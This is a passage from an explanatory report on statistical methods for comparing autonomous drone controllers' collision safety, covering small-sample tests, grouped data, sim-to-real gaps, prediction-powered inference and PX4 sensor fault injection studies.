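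The negative binomial model allows for such bursts by giving every flight its own breach rate. The variance of the counts becomes

μ + μ²/k,

where μ is the mean number of breaches per flight and k describes how evenly the flights share the risk. A very large k brings back the Poisson model, and a small k means that a few flights have most of the breaches. Regression with this model can also take wind or flight length into account. However, estimating k takes many flights with breaches, and here there are only seven.

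A permutation test by flight works with much less data. A computer randomly divides the 72 flights' breach counts between the two controllers, 36 each, thousands of times. It counts how often the two totals differ by at least 8, the difference in the real test. This happens in about 65% of the random divisions, so p = 0.65. One flight had eight breaches, and whichever controller is assigned that flight's count usually ends up with most of the total.

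The shuffling keeps each flight's breach count whole, so it needs no assumption about how breaches within a flight are related. It does require flights that are interchangeable between the controllers, with similar lengths and routes. If the flights were paired by route, the evaluator should swap counts only within each pair. The flight with eight breaches still deserves investigation, because it may reveal a fault that the other flights did not trigger.

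### Clearance and other graded measures

The tests for graded measures compare different properties of the data, and they can even favour different controllers. Suppose the smallest clearances in ten flights with each controller, in centimetres, are:

- **A:** 28, 29, 30, 30, 31, 31, 32, 32, 33, 34
- **B:** 3, 4, 45, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55, 57

| Test | What it compares | Favours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
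| Welch's t-test | Average clearance, 31 cm and 41 cm | B | 0.14 |
| Mann–Whitney rank test | Chance that a random flight by B has more clearance than one by A, here 80% | B | 0.02 |
| Permutation test | Flights closer than 10 cm, none and two | A | 0.47 |

Welch's test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of flights. It allows the controllers to have different spreads, as they do here, but the p-value is only approximate. Snyder and colleagues warn that methods of this kind have no guaranteed error rate in the small samples common in robotics.

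The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the clearances, so its result is the same whether B's worst flight cleared the obstacle by 3 cm or by 20 cm. Its p-value is calculated under the null hypothesis that both controllers have exactly the same distribution of clearances, so a large difference in spread can make the p-value misleading. The Brunner–Munzel test does not assume identical distributions, and gives p = 0.05 here instead of 0.02.

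A permutation test shuffles the controller labels and works with any statistic the evaluator chooses in advance. For collision safety, the number of very close passes is more relevant than the average or the typical flight, so a significant rank test would be a poor reason to install B. B looks worse on close passes, though two flights are too few to establish that.

If both controllers flew the same scenarios, the evaluator should subtract one clearance from the other in each scenario and then test the differences. The sign test, the simplest option, uses only the number of scenarios in which each controller did better. Gao and colleagues reported such counts after changing how ScanDreamer learns to handle the last stretch before the goal. The final approach became shorter in 3,755 episodes and longer in 288. They counted only episodes in which both versions reached the goal, which is reasonable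 for arrival times. The same filter would ruin a clearance comparison because it would discard every collision.

### Flights that share a layout

Repeated flights on the same obstacle layout tend to have similar outcomes, so the tests above overstate the evidence if they treat each flight as independent. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' trials with robot arms show the same problem. They tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions, five times each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of their 25 runs, but both always succeeded from three of the positions, so the whole gap came from ten runs per policy at the other two.

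A cluster bootstrap handles this by resampling layouts instead of flights. With 40 layouts, it works as follows:

1. Draw 40 layouts at random from the 40, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every layout drawn, include all its flights by both controllers.
3. Calculate the difference between the collision rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

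The bootstrap interval will be too narrow if there are only a few layouts. With five, no bootstrap can show how the controllers would perform on a sixth layout.

Mixed-effects logistic regression describes the same structure with an equation. If p is the chance of a collision in a particular flight, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + u,

where x is 1 for the new controller and 0 for the baseline, and u measures how dangerous the layout is. The model assumes that u follows a bell curve across layouts. If b is −0.7, the new controller has half the baseline's odds of a collision on any given layout, which would reduce a 10% risk to about 5%. The equation can also include wind or speed, and it copes with unequal numbers of repeats. In return, it needs dozens of layouts and a fair number of collisions. For a simple comparison, the bootstrap assumes less and is easier to explain.

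Readers can sometimes check whether grouping could overturn a published result. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), policies flew a simulated drone through 36 forests, with five missions in each. One policy completed 38 of the 180 missions on its own and 94 with a runtime shield that corrects dangerous commands. Sixty-eight missions succeeded only with the shield and 12 only without it. McNemar's test, which treats all 180 pairs as independent, gives p = 10⁻¹⁰.

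In the worst case, the five missions in each forest carry no more information than one. Dividing by √5 would then reduce the difference from 6.3 standard errors to 2.8, with p about 0.005, so the shield's benefit would still be statistically significant. The evidence that one unshielded policy beat another (29 missions won, 14 lost, p = 0.03) is much less robust, because a correlation of just 0.1 between missions in the same forest would raise p above 0.05.

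Networks trained by the same method also form a group, which affects how to read the ScanDreamer results. The three networks trained without the penalty collided in 9.9% of episodes on average (standard deviation 3.1 points), compared with 3.6% (standard deviation 0.3 points) for the three trained with it. Welch's test on these six networks gives p = 0.07. The episodes show that these particular networks differ, but the evidence that the penalty would make future networks safer is weaker. The same test comparing ScanDreamer with AirDreamer gives p = 0.004, so ScanDreamer's advantage probably comes from the method.

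Gao and colleagues report a difference only if it points the same way in all three pairs of networks. That rule would be a weak significance test, because all three pairs would agree 25% of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

### When one controller never collides

Suppose the new controller has no collisions in 50 flights and the baseline has six in 50. Fisher's test gives p = 0.03. Adjusting for wind and speed as well requires logistic regression, but the ordinary version can't give a finite estimate of the controller's effect when one controller has no collisions.

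Fitting the regression means choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Because the new controller never collided, lowering its estimated odds of collision always makes the data more probable, so the estimate of b decreases without limit, a problem called separation. The software stops at an arbitrary, large negative value with an enormous standard error, and often reports a p-value close to 1 even though the difference is clear.

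Firth's correction adds a penalty against extreme coefficients. Instead of the log-likelihood ln L(β), the software maximises

ln L(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|,

where β stands for all the coefficients and |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how much the data reveal about them. As the estimated collision risk approaches zero, the determinant also approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, which stops the coefficient from running away.

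When the controller is the only variable, the correction is equivalent to adding half a collision and half a clean flight to each group. The odds of a collision become 0.5/50.5 for the new controller and 6.5/44.5 for the baseline, so the estimated odds are about 15 times lower with the new controller. The usual test with this method gives p = 0.01. The factor of 15 depends heavily on the added half collision, so the report should also give its wide interval and the raw counts.

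Suhas and colleagues used the correction to find how weak a motor can become before landings turn unsafe. They simulated 30 landings at each of seven levels of remaining motor effectiveness, from 49.52% to 49.58%. The numbers of safe landings were 0, 0, 3, 10, 18, 22 and 30, so the data were close to separated. They estimated from the regression that half the landings are safe at about 49.56% effectiveness. This precise figure applies only to the one drone they simulated, and changing its mass by 10% moved the boundary by up to five percentage points.

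### The Bayesian alternative

A buyer usually wants to know the probability that the new controller is safer. A Bayesian analysis can provide that probability, but none of these p-values is a measure of it.

If a new controller collides in 2 of 50 flights and another collides in 7 of 50, a uniform prior for each collision rate gives a 95% probability that the new controller is safer. Fisher's two-sided p-value for the same data is 0.16. These results are compatible. The p-value is the probability that equally safe controllers would produce a gap at least this large. The 95% is the probability that the new controller has the lower collision rate, given a prior that assumes the rates differ.

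A sceptic might instead assign a 50% prior probability to the two controllers having exactly the same rate, because many changes to a network make no difference. With the same data and otherwise uniform priors, this probability rises to 62%. Both calculations are correct, but they support opposite decisions because they use different priors.

The Bayesian approach is most useful when a team has relevant experience to put into the prior, or when a decision depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. It also suits grouped data, because a Bayesian mixed-effects model still gives usable estimates with few layouts, provided the prior for how much layouts differ is reasonable. When there are only a handful of collisions, a report should show the result under at least two priors, one of them sceptical.

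### Many comparisons

Twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Drone evaluations quickly reach twenty tests because each extra baseline, course, speed or outcome adds another.

Callari and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, requiring a p-value below 0.05/3, or 0.0167, for each of three types of aircraft. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives with more power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

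*Aero-VPA* reports ten comparisons between unshielded policies without correcting for multiple testing. The three smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0051 and 0.0315, and each would be significant on its own at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/10, or 0.005, so only the first passes. Holm's method gives the second a limit of 0.05/9, or 0.0056, so it passes as well. The third fails under both methods, as its Holm limit is 0.05/8, or 0.0063.

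Naming one main comparison in advance reduces the need to correct for multiple tests. The main tests in *Aero-VPA* are the six comparisons of a policy with and without its shield, and all six remain significant after Holm's correction. *NeutronGym* contains more than a dozen tests and uses a rougher rule, treating only p-values below 0.001 as confirmation.

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the team counts every test it ran. If it tested five outcomes and published only the one that favoured its controller, readers can't correct for the other four.

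### Showing that a controller is as safe

When a new controller is faster or cheaper, the team may only want to show that it is no less safe than the baseline. A non-significant difference doesn't show this. If each controller collides in 3 of 50 flights, the p-value is 1, but the new controller's true collision rate could still be about 9 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new controller's collision rate is higher by at least a margin M, which the team has to disprove. The team sets M before the flights as the largest increase it would accept. It then calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit for the increase and claims non-inferiority only if that limit is below M. In the example, the new controller would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

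If both controllers truly collide at the same rate p, the number of flights needed with each is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

for 80% power. With a collision rate of 5%, a margin of 5 points takes about 235 flights per controller, and a margin of 2 points about 1,470. A 5-point margin is cheap because it is generous, since it would accept a controller that collides almost twice as often as the baseline. The margin should come from the harm that extra collisions would cause, not from the number of flights the team can afford.

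The test plan in *Aero-VPA* includes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 percentage points on the success rate, but the experiments so far don't cover it. A margin on success can't replace one on collisions, because two policies could succeed equally often while one fails by crashing and the other by running out of time.

The ScanDreamer study found that the change to the final approach had no consistent effect on collisions, but this may be weak evidence that the change makes no difference. Collisions averaged 3.6% with the change and 3.4% without it. With three networks of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 points either way, so training without the change could still double the collision rate.

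A dangerous controller can also easily pass a non-inferiority test if the course is too easy. On a nearly empty course, neither controller will hit anything, so after enough flights the dangerous one will appear as safe as the baseline. The test therefore needs courses on which the baseline is known to collide at a measurable rate, or on which a deliberately weakened controller does noticeably worse.

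## How well do simulated collision rates predict real flights?

Engineers at Delft University of Technology used simulation to train the neural networks for an autonomous drone that won an international race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The simulator predicted the drone's finishing times well, but its crash rate less accurately. Studies of slower drones found similar gaps. A simulated collision rate is more useful when the team also flies some of the simulated scenarios for real, because the differences show how much the rate needs correcting.

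### Finishing times and crashes in Abu Dhabi

In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe six networks, named M16 to M23 after their fastest real times in seconds. The course was two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 m wide. They ran each network 100 times in simulation, varying thrust, drag, motor response and other physical parameters of the drone by 30% (domain randomization). Each network succeeded in about 90% of its runs, and the average simulated times closely matched the real ones.

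The real crash rates matched less well, because the simulator didn't accurately model errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. The real drone calculates its position from the gate corners in its camera images. In its fastest successful flight, it found enough corners for this in only 963 of 1,620 images. Between these position fixes, it relied on inertial sensors, whose errors build up. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes similar drift in another racing drone, especially when fast manoeuvres blur the images. The Delft drone's flexible camera mount could also shift in a crash, making the camera's assumed angle wrong. An error of two degrees makes a gate 5 m away appear about 17 cm from its true position.

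The most reliable network, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights, or 88.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 76% to 95%. Its simulated success rate was similar, at 90%, but the failures had different causes. Most of M23's mishaps came from hardware faults or development work, which the simulator didn't include. The simulated failures came from deliberately randomizing the drone's physical parameters by 30%, a figure that wasn't chosen to reproduce the real crash rate. Randomizing them by 10% would probably have caused fewer failures, and by 50% more. The simulated rate therefore measures tolerance of modelling errors.

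Bahnam and colleagues also report a trade-off between speed and reliability. M17, which won the main time trial, succeeded in 5 of 7 flights. There were too few flights to confirm the trade-off on their own, since Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.25 for the difference in success rate between M17 and M23. M16 was faster than M17, with a time of 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, but the results of the final list no finishing time for M16 or its human opponent.

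The training settings fit this trade-off. The engineers trained M23 with stronger randomization than M16 and a smaller simulated gate, which probably left M23 more room for position errors. The simulated success rates, where M16 reached 94%, did not reflect this more cautious training. However, the test could not have detected small differences, because with 100 runs per network, a success rate of 90% has a confidence interval from about 83% to 94%.

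### Rates, rankings and individual failures

A simulator may predict the collision rate correctly, put controllers in the right order of safety, or show which scenarios a controller will fail in. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, as these invented collision rates illustrate:

| | Controller A, simulated and real | Controller B, simulated and real | Rates | Ranking |
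|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 2%, 10% | 4%, 20% | Far too low | Correct |
| Simulator 2 | 9%, 10% | 10%, 9% | Nearly correct | Reversed |
| Simulator 3 | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | Correct | Correct |

Even Simulator 3 could mislead an engineer who is looking for faults. Its drones might collide in narrow gaps, while the real ones fly into thin wires that the camera misses. Widening the drone's margin in narrow gaps would then lower the simulated collision rate without changing the real one.

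An operator who has to meet a safety limit needs an accurate collision rate, while a researcher choosing between two reward functions needs only a correct ranking. The individual failures matter most to someone trying to fix the controller.

### Predicting the rate

A few real flights can rarely show that a simulated rate is wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts collisions in 6% of flights. Rejecting that prediction as too low at the 5% level would take at least four collisions in 20 real flights. If the real rate were 12%, twice the prediction, only about one such test in five would have that many. Twenty flights without a collision wouldn't show that the prediction was too high either.

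Testing a policy in a second simulator can show, before any real flight, that its predicted collision rate may not hold outside the training simulator. When Tan and colleagues moved their policy from the training simulator to Gazebo, it followed the commanded velocity almost as well as before, with a 13% higher tracking cost. But the deepest incursion into an obstacle, averaged across runs, rose from 0.1 mm to 19 mm. Since no run went deeper than 97 mm, the drone must have entered an obstacle in at least 20 of the 100 Gazebo runs. In the large test in the training simulator, it did so in 0.44% of scenarios.

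The policy's small safety margin explains much of this jump. In 5% of scenarios in the training simulator, the drone's centre came within 1.8 cm of an obstacle or entered it. Its positions in the two simulators typically differed by 37 cm, so many near misses could become collisions. Another policy in the same study stayed at least 66 cm from obstacles in 95% of scenarios, so its collision rate would probably have changed less.

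The real drone had no incursions in ten flights that repeated a tenth of the Gazebo cases, but ten flights are too few to show that Gazebo was too pessimistic. The real flights were also easier in one respect, because the policy avoided virtual cylinders at exactly known positions and the physical obstacles only represented them. Together with motion capture, this removed most of the position error that affected the racing drone.

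For geofences, how well simulation matches reality can depend on where the boundary lies. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, tested a 10 kg drone with eight rotors. Its learned controller counteracts wind by adjusting a conventional controller's velocity commands by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. They flew the drone outdoors five times, then repeated the routes in simulation, estimating the wind from how the real drone drifted when it held only its altitude. The table shows averages for the E-shaped route, which the drone followed in four of the five real flights.

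| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the planned line | 0.49 m | 1.18 m |
| Greatest distance from the planned line | 2.00 m | 4.62 m |
| Time outside a 2 m corridor | 0% | 15.9% |
| Time outside a 5 m corridor | 0% | 0% |

The simulator predicted no excursions from the 2 m corridor, although some occurred in real flights, while its prediction for the 5 m corridor was correct. A slight increase in simulated deviation could also have changed the 2 m prediction, because the greatest simulated deviation averaged 1.996 m, 4 mm short of the limit. Comparing the full range of simulated and real distances would have revealed the problem whichever corridor width was used.

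### Preserving the ranking

Researchers often hope that a simulator with inaccurate collision rates will still rank controllers correctly. This is reasonable if its errors affect all the controllers equally. For example, if every simulated gap is 10 cm too wide, all of them will probably collide less often in simulation than in real flights.

A simulator that leaves out a source of failure favours the controller most exposed to it. Suppose a cautious controller and a fast one each fail in 10% of simulated flights, but blurred images cause the fast one to crash in another 15% of real flights. The two would tie in simulation, and if the fast controller did slightly better there, it would rank as safer despite failing more often in real flights.

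Changing the hardware can also reverse a ranking of policies. A communication delay ruled out rotor-level policies on Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, but Bahnam and colleagues ran such a policy directly on the flight controller, 500 times a second, and won the race with it. Simulating the wrong delay could therefore lead developers to choose the wrong type of policy.

Simulated results also depend on the choice of scenarios. In Tan and colleagues' standard simulated test, the policy with the wide margin never collided and always reached the goal. They then doubled the number of obstacles to eight and reduced the minimum spacing from 1.4 m to 0.5 m. In 2,112 of these denser scenarios, the wide-margin policy reached the goal 58.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for their own policy. In the worst 5% of scenarios, it went at least 38 cm into an obstacle, compared with 19 cm for theirs. If the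 real site is more crowded than the simulated one, even a simulator with perfect physics can rank the policies incorrectly.

Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) report a ranking of test conditions that did carry over from simulation to real flights in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*. Their 56 g drone has an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking complete pictures. They trained the policy in a simplified simulator that calculates these changes from the edges of obstacles. In a more realistic simulator, the policy succeeded in 25 of 30 rooms with plain surfaces and 21 of 30 with textured ones. The real drone succeeded in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in three arenas of increasing difficulty.

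Ou and colleagues write that the ranking of conditions in simulation predicted their ranking in reality, but the evidence is weak. The real drone failed in three of its 17 flights. If the arenas were equally difficult, chance would put them in the expected order about 13% of the time. The simulated conditions also had different surface textures but the same obstacle layout, whereas the real arenas had different obstacles.

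The overall success rate in real flights was 82%, with an exact 95% interval from 57% to 96%. This is consistent with both simulated success rates, 83% in plain rooms and 70% in textured ones.

Ou and colleagues compared four controllers in simulation but flew only their own, so their study can't show whether the simulator ranks controllers correctly. Testing that would require running several controllers both in simulation and in real flight, with enough flights to tell them apart. A simulator that ranked controllers at random would order two correctly half the time, but five only 1 time in 120.

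### Finding the same failures

Both crashes in Ou and colleagues' hardest arena happened in densely cluttered spots, as did many of the simulated failures. This may reflect a weakness of the policy, but any drone is more likely to crash where there are more obstacles. Stronger evidence would come from rebuilding each real course in the simulator and checking whether the simulated drone hits the same obstacle.

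The policy transferred successfully to real flight even though its simulated training images didn't look real. In a recording from a real flight, 66% of the pixels were active, compared with 15% in the training simulator, which left out most background texture but kept the moving edges of obstacles. Realistic images also aren't a reliable sign that failures in simulation will match those in real flight.

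When simulated and real results don't match, engineers can compare the sensor data to find where the simulation went wrong. Coursey and colleagues compared the distribution of each measured quantity in real and simulated flights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The drone's heading stood out because the simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the drone towards the next waypoint.

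They then trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct measurements from simulated flights. Such a network reconstructs unfamiliar data poorly, so large errors show where a real flight differs from the simulation. The largest errors came when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way to the simulated drone. Without the heading data, the errors were much smaller.

This explains most of the mismatch in the data, but not necessarily the drone's larger deviations from its route, since it didn't stray noticeably further when flying south. The real flights also used a different airframe and low-level controller, and the wind was only estimated. Repeating the simulation with the real heading rule would show how much of the gap disappears.

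### Safety proofs outdoors

A mathematical safety proof depends on a model of the drone, just as a simulation does. Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, tested a controller based on control barrier functions at Carnegie Mellon University. These functions restrict the drone's acceleration so that it can't enter a forbidden zone. If h is the remaining distance to the zone, a typical rule of this kind allows only accelerations for which

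ḧ + k₁ḣ + k₀h ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which the distance changes, ḧ is the rate at which ḣ changes, and k₁ and k₀ are positive constants. The drone's maximum allowed approach speed falls as it gets closer. With suitable constants and a safe start, h never becomes negative.

In 4 of 16 outdoor tests, the drone failed to stay safe. The main causes were sudden errors in the estimated position, outside disturbances that the model didn't include, and a delay before the drone followed acceleration commands. If the estimated position is wrong, the controller calculates the wrong value of h. A gust adds acceleration that hasn't been checked against the rule, and a delay makes the checked acceleration arrive too late.

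The tests show that the proof's assumptions failed outdoors, but they give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with an exact 95% interval of 7% to 52%. A simulation built on the same assumptions would have shown no violations, however many flights it included.

### Correcting a simulated rate with real flights

A team with thousands of simulated flights and a few dozen real ones can use both with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many predictions with a few real measurements. The simulated results serve as the predictions. Astronomers can use the same method to combine a computer's classifications of many galaxies with human classifications of a few.

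The team flies n scenarios both in simulation and for real, and simulates N further scenarios. Let S be 1 if the simulated drone collides and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the same for the real drone. The estimated real collision rate is

(average of S over the N further runs) + (average of R − S over the n pairs).

The second term corrects the simulator's error. If the simulator produces too few collisions, R − S is positive on average and raises the estimate by the right amount. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate still equals the true rate on average over many repetitions.

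Suppose the drone collides in 6% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 40 scenarios that are each both flown and simulated, it collides in five of the real flights and three of the simulated ones. The average difference is 2/40, or 5 percentage points, so the estimated real rate is 6% + 5% = 11%.

The real flights alone would give a collision rate of 5/40, or 12.5%. The combined estimate is lower because the 40 scenarios were slightly harder than usual. Their simulated runs ended in collisions 7.5% of the time, compared with 6% in the larger sample, and the method subtracts the extra 1.5 percentage points.

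The standard error is

√(Var(R − S)/n + Var(S)/N),

where Var is the variance. It depends on how many simulated collisions happen in the same scenarios as real ones:

| Simulated collisions that coincide with real ones | Standard error of the 11% estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3.5 points |
| 2 of 3 | 5.0 points |
| 1 of 3 | 6.1 points |
| 0 of 3 | 7.0 points |

The 40 real flights alone give an estimate with a standard error of 5.2 points. If all three simulated collisions coincide with real ones, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 90 real flights. If none do, adding the simulator makes the estimate less precise. For real outcomes R and simulated outcomes S, Var(R − S) equals Var(R) + Var(S) − 2Cov(R, S), so the simulator helps only if 2Cov(R, S) exceeds Var(S). In this example, that requires a correlation of at least about 0.4.

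A simulator can help estimate the real collision rate here if its collisions occur in the same scenarios as real ones, even if it misses half of the real collisions. If it fails in the wrong scenarios, it can be useless for this purpose even when its average rate is exactly right. More simulated runs can't make up for poor agreement on individual failures. Even an unlimited number would reduce the best standard error in the table by less than 0.1 points.

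### SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to robot arms. Its method, SureSim, includes the paired simulations in the simulated average and uses WSR, a betting-based method like N-SCORE, to calculate a single interval for the whole estimate. The interval is therefore valid for small samples and doesn't assume a bell curve.

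They tested policies that pick up toy kitchen items, using about 120 real objects and a 3D model of each. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, plus hundreds or thousands of additional simulations. Scores included partial credit, such as for grasping an object but failing to release it in the right place.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
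|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The reduction in real trials is measured against the number that would give an equally narrow interval without simulation. At a correlation of 0.72, hundreds of extra simulations reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, a useful but modest improvement.

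In the last row, the simulator correctly showed that the fourth position was harder than the other three, but it did not predict individual results or help estimate the success rate. Within the three easier positions, its scores were unrelated to the real ones.

Because a single trial is noisy, Badithela and colleagues simulated each paired starting position 20 times with small shifts and averaged the scores. They warn that pairing one real pass-or-fail trial with one simulated trial is unlikely to give a high correlation. A drone team could also simulate each paired course 20 times and use the share of collisions as S, provided it treats the additional courses the same way. Each real outcome would still be a single yes or no, so the savings may be smaller for collision rates than for robot arms scored with partial credit.

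SureSim also has a hedged version, which reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval from the real trials alone. This limits the loss if the simulator is useless. A related method, the control variate, uses the measured correlation between simulated and real results to set the weight of the simulated ones. When Badithela and colleagues tested this method with one simulator in place of the real world, adding more simulations sometimes made its intervals contain the true average less often. The method estimates its uncertainty from the few paired trials, and this estimate can be too low.

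### What the correction assumes

The method tolerates an inaccurate simulator, but the scenarios have to meet several conditions:

- **The same source of scenarios.** The paired and additional scenarios must be independent draws from the same distribution. If the team flies only the safer courses for real, the correction will be wrong for the others. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this condition, because most of their additional objects came from a different collection than the real ones.
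- **A simulator fixed in advance.** If engineers adjust the simulator until it matches the 40 real flights, the differences in those flights no longer show how wrong it is elsewhere. They need separate flights for tuning.
- **The right real conditions.** Indoor flights with motion capture can correct a simulated rate for indoor flights with motion capture. They provide no correction for the position errors of an outdoor drone.

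Real scenarios are harder to recreate in simulation when the wind matters, because the team can measure obstacle positions to the centimetre but can't record every gust along the route. Leaving gusts out lowers the correlation between simulated and real results, which makes the simulation less useful, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

A comparison between two controllers needs a separate correction for each, because the simulator's error may differ between them. If each corrected rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and the errors are independent, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 5 points. A 2-point lead in simulation would then be too small to show which controller collides less often in real flights.

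### Why rare collisions make the intervals fragile

With 40 pairs, each real collision moves the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. If a scorer counted one more brush against a net as a collision, the 11% in the example would become 13.5%.

The standard error is also unreliable, because it depends on a handful of mismatches. If two of the 40 pairs had collisions in both simulation and real flight, and the other 38 had none, every difference would be zero and the formula would give a rate of 6% with a standard error of 0.5 points. But 40 agreements are compatible with simulation and reality disagreeing in up to 7.2% of scenarios, so the real collision rate could be about 13%.

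A more cautious calculation removes much of the apparent gain. In the best case of the original example, a bell-curve interval around 11% has an upper limit of about 18%. Two of the 40 pairs in that case had a collision only in reality, and the exact upper limit on the rate of such pairs is 16.9%. Adding this to the simulated collision rate of 6% gives an upper limit of about 23%. The real flights alone give 27%, so the 2,000 simulated runs lower the limit by only 4 percentage points.

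If a controller collides in 1% of real flights, 40 pairs of real and simulated flights have about a two-in-three chance of including no real collision. Without one, the correction can only lower the simulated collision rate or leave it unchanged. A team testing such a controller needs far more paired flights, or harder courses for both the real and the simulated drone.

Clearance, the drone's distance from obstacles, can be compared in every pair of simulated and real flights. A team could use it to check whether and where the simulator gets that distance wrong. SureSim can use clearance as its score if the score has fixed limits, but the resulting interval would be for average clearance, not the collision rate.

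## How do sensor failures change the comparison?

A controller that is safer than another in normal flight may be more dangerous when a sensor fails. Evaluators check for this by deliberately corrupting or cutting a sensor signal during a trial, a method called fault injection. These tests need many flights, because each combination of sensor, fault and timing is a separate condition. The overall comparison also depends on how often each fault occurs in service, which few teams know.

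### What testers can inject

PX4's *System Failure Injection* page lists these faults for the autopilot's sensors:

- **Off:** the sensor stops sending data.
- **Stuck:** it repeats the same value.
- **Wrong:** it sends plausible but false values. Gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers get a constant error.
- **Garbage:** it sends random noise. For gyroscopes and accelerometers, PX4 adds the noise to the real measurement.
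- **Drift:** its error grows with time.
- **Slow, delayed and intermittent:** the data arrive less often, late or with gaps.

The next table shows which faults take effect in the development version of PX4, both on real drones and in three simulators: Gazebo, the older Gazebo Classic, and PX4's built-in SIH.

| Sensor | Faults that take effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope, accelerometer | off, stuck, wrong, garbage, drift | none |
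| Compass, barometer, distance sensor | off, stuck | none |
| Satellite receiver | off, stuck, wrong | none |
| Airspeed sensor | off, stuck, wrong | no "stuck" in Gazebo Classic; nothing in SIH or on real drones |
| Visual odometry (motion estimated from images) | off, stuck | only "off" in Gazebo Classic; nothing in SIH or on real drones |
| Optical flow | none | |

No sensor in the table supports the slow, delayed or intermittent faults, so testers have to program these themselves. They also have to program faults in the images that many policies use to fly, because PX4 has no command for corrupting them. The "wrong" fault for satellite receivers changes the reported signal quality but not the position, so testers can't use it to simulate an attacker who sends false positions.

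PX4 may also accept a command that has no effect. On a real drone, for example, it accepts a command to turn off the airspeed sensor, but the sensor keeps working. Unless evaluators check the logged signal, they will count an ordinary flight as one that survived a fault. Support for injecting faults was more limited in the older version 1.14, for which PX4 listed only Gazebo Classic as a supported simulator and warned that many faults were not broadly implemented.

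### 840 faulty flights over Valencia

*A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience* (Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, University of Coimbra, 2024) added a custom fault injector to PX4 and simulated ten drone missions over Valencia. Ninety seconds after takeoff, the gyroscopes, the accelerometers or both began to give false readings. These followed one of seven patterns: a fixed random value, zero, the last value before the fault, random values, the lowest possible value, the highest possible value, or the true value plus noise. Applying the seven patterns to the three sensor choices gave 21 faults, each lasting 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. Each fault also affected all the backup sensors, so switching to a spare didn't help.

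To measure how far the drones strayed, Khan and colleagues gave each one two safety bubbles:

- inner radius = D_o + max(D_s, D_m)
- outer radius = R × inner radius × max(1, D)

D_o is the size of the drone, D_s the manufacturer's recommended safety distance, and D_m the greatest distance the drone can cover between two position reports. D is the distance it is likely to cover before the next report, given its airspeed. R is the risk in the surrounding airspace and was 1 throughout. The outer formula is flawed because it uses a distance in metres as a multiplier. If distances were measured in feet, the outer bubble of a moving drone could be more than three times as large.

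Khan and colleagues also don't state how they counted violations. The outer bubble is never smaller than the inner one, so a drone outside the outer bubble is also outside the inner one. Yet noisy gyroscopes led to an average of 20.7 outer violations and only 16.0 inner ones. This is possible if each crossing counts as a violation, since a drone can wobble across the outer edge without returning to the inner bubble.

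The outcomes of the missions are easier to interpret. The table converts the published figures into shares of all 210 flights at each duration.

| Duration of fault | Completed | Ended by failsafe | Crashed | Inner violations per flight | Outer violations per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 22% | 58% | 18.3 | 17.8 |
| 5 seconds | 15% | 23% | 62% | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| 10 seconds | 11% | 27% | 62% | 21.0 | 19.2 |
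| 30 seconds | 10% | 59% | 30% | 24.5 | 21.7 |

All ten missions succeeded when there was no fault. With 30-second faults, only about 10% succeeded, half the rate with two-second faults. But the longest faults caused the fewest crashes, because the autopilot activated its failsafe much more often. The failsafe takes at least 1.9 seconds to respond, so a two-second fault can destabilize the drone and end before the autopilot reacts.

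Whether 30-second faults are worse than two-second ones therefore depends on how the failsafe flights ended, which the study doesn't report. A drone can hardly make a controlled landing while all its gyroscopes give false readings, so some of these flights may have ended in a crash as well. (The paper's discussion puts the failsafe's share of failed missions at 62.5%, but its tables imply about 38%. The higher figure is close to the share of crashes.)

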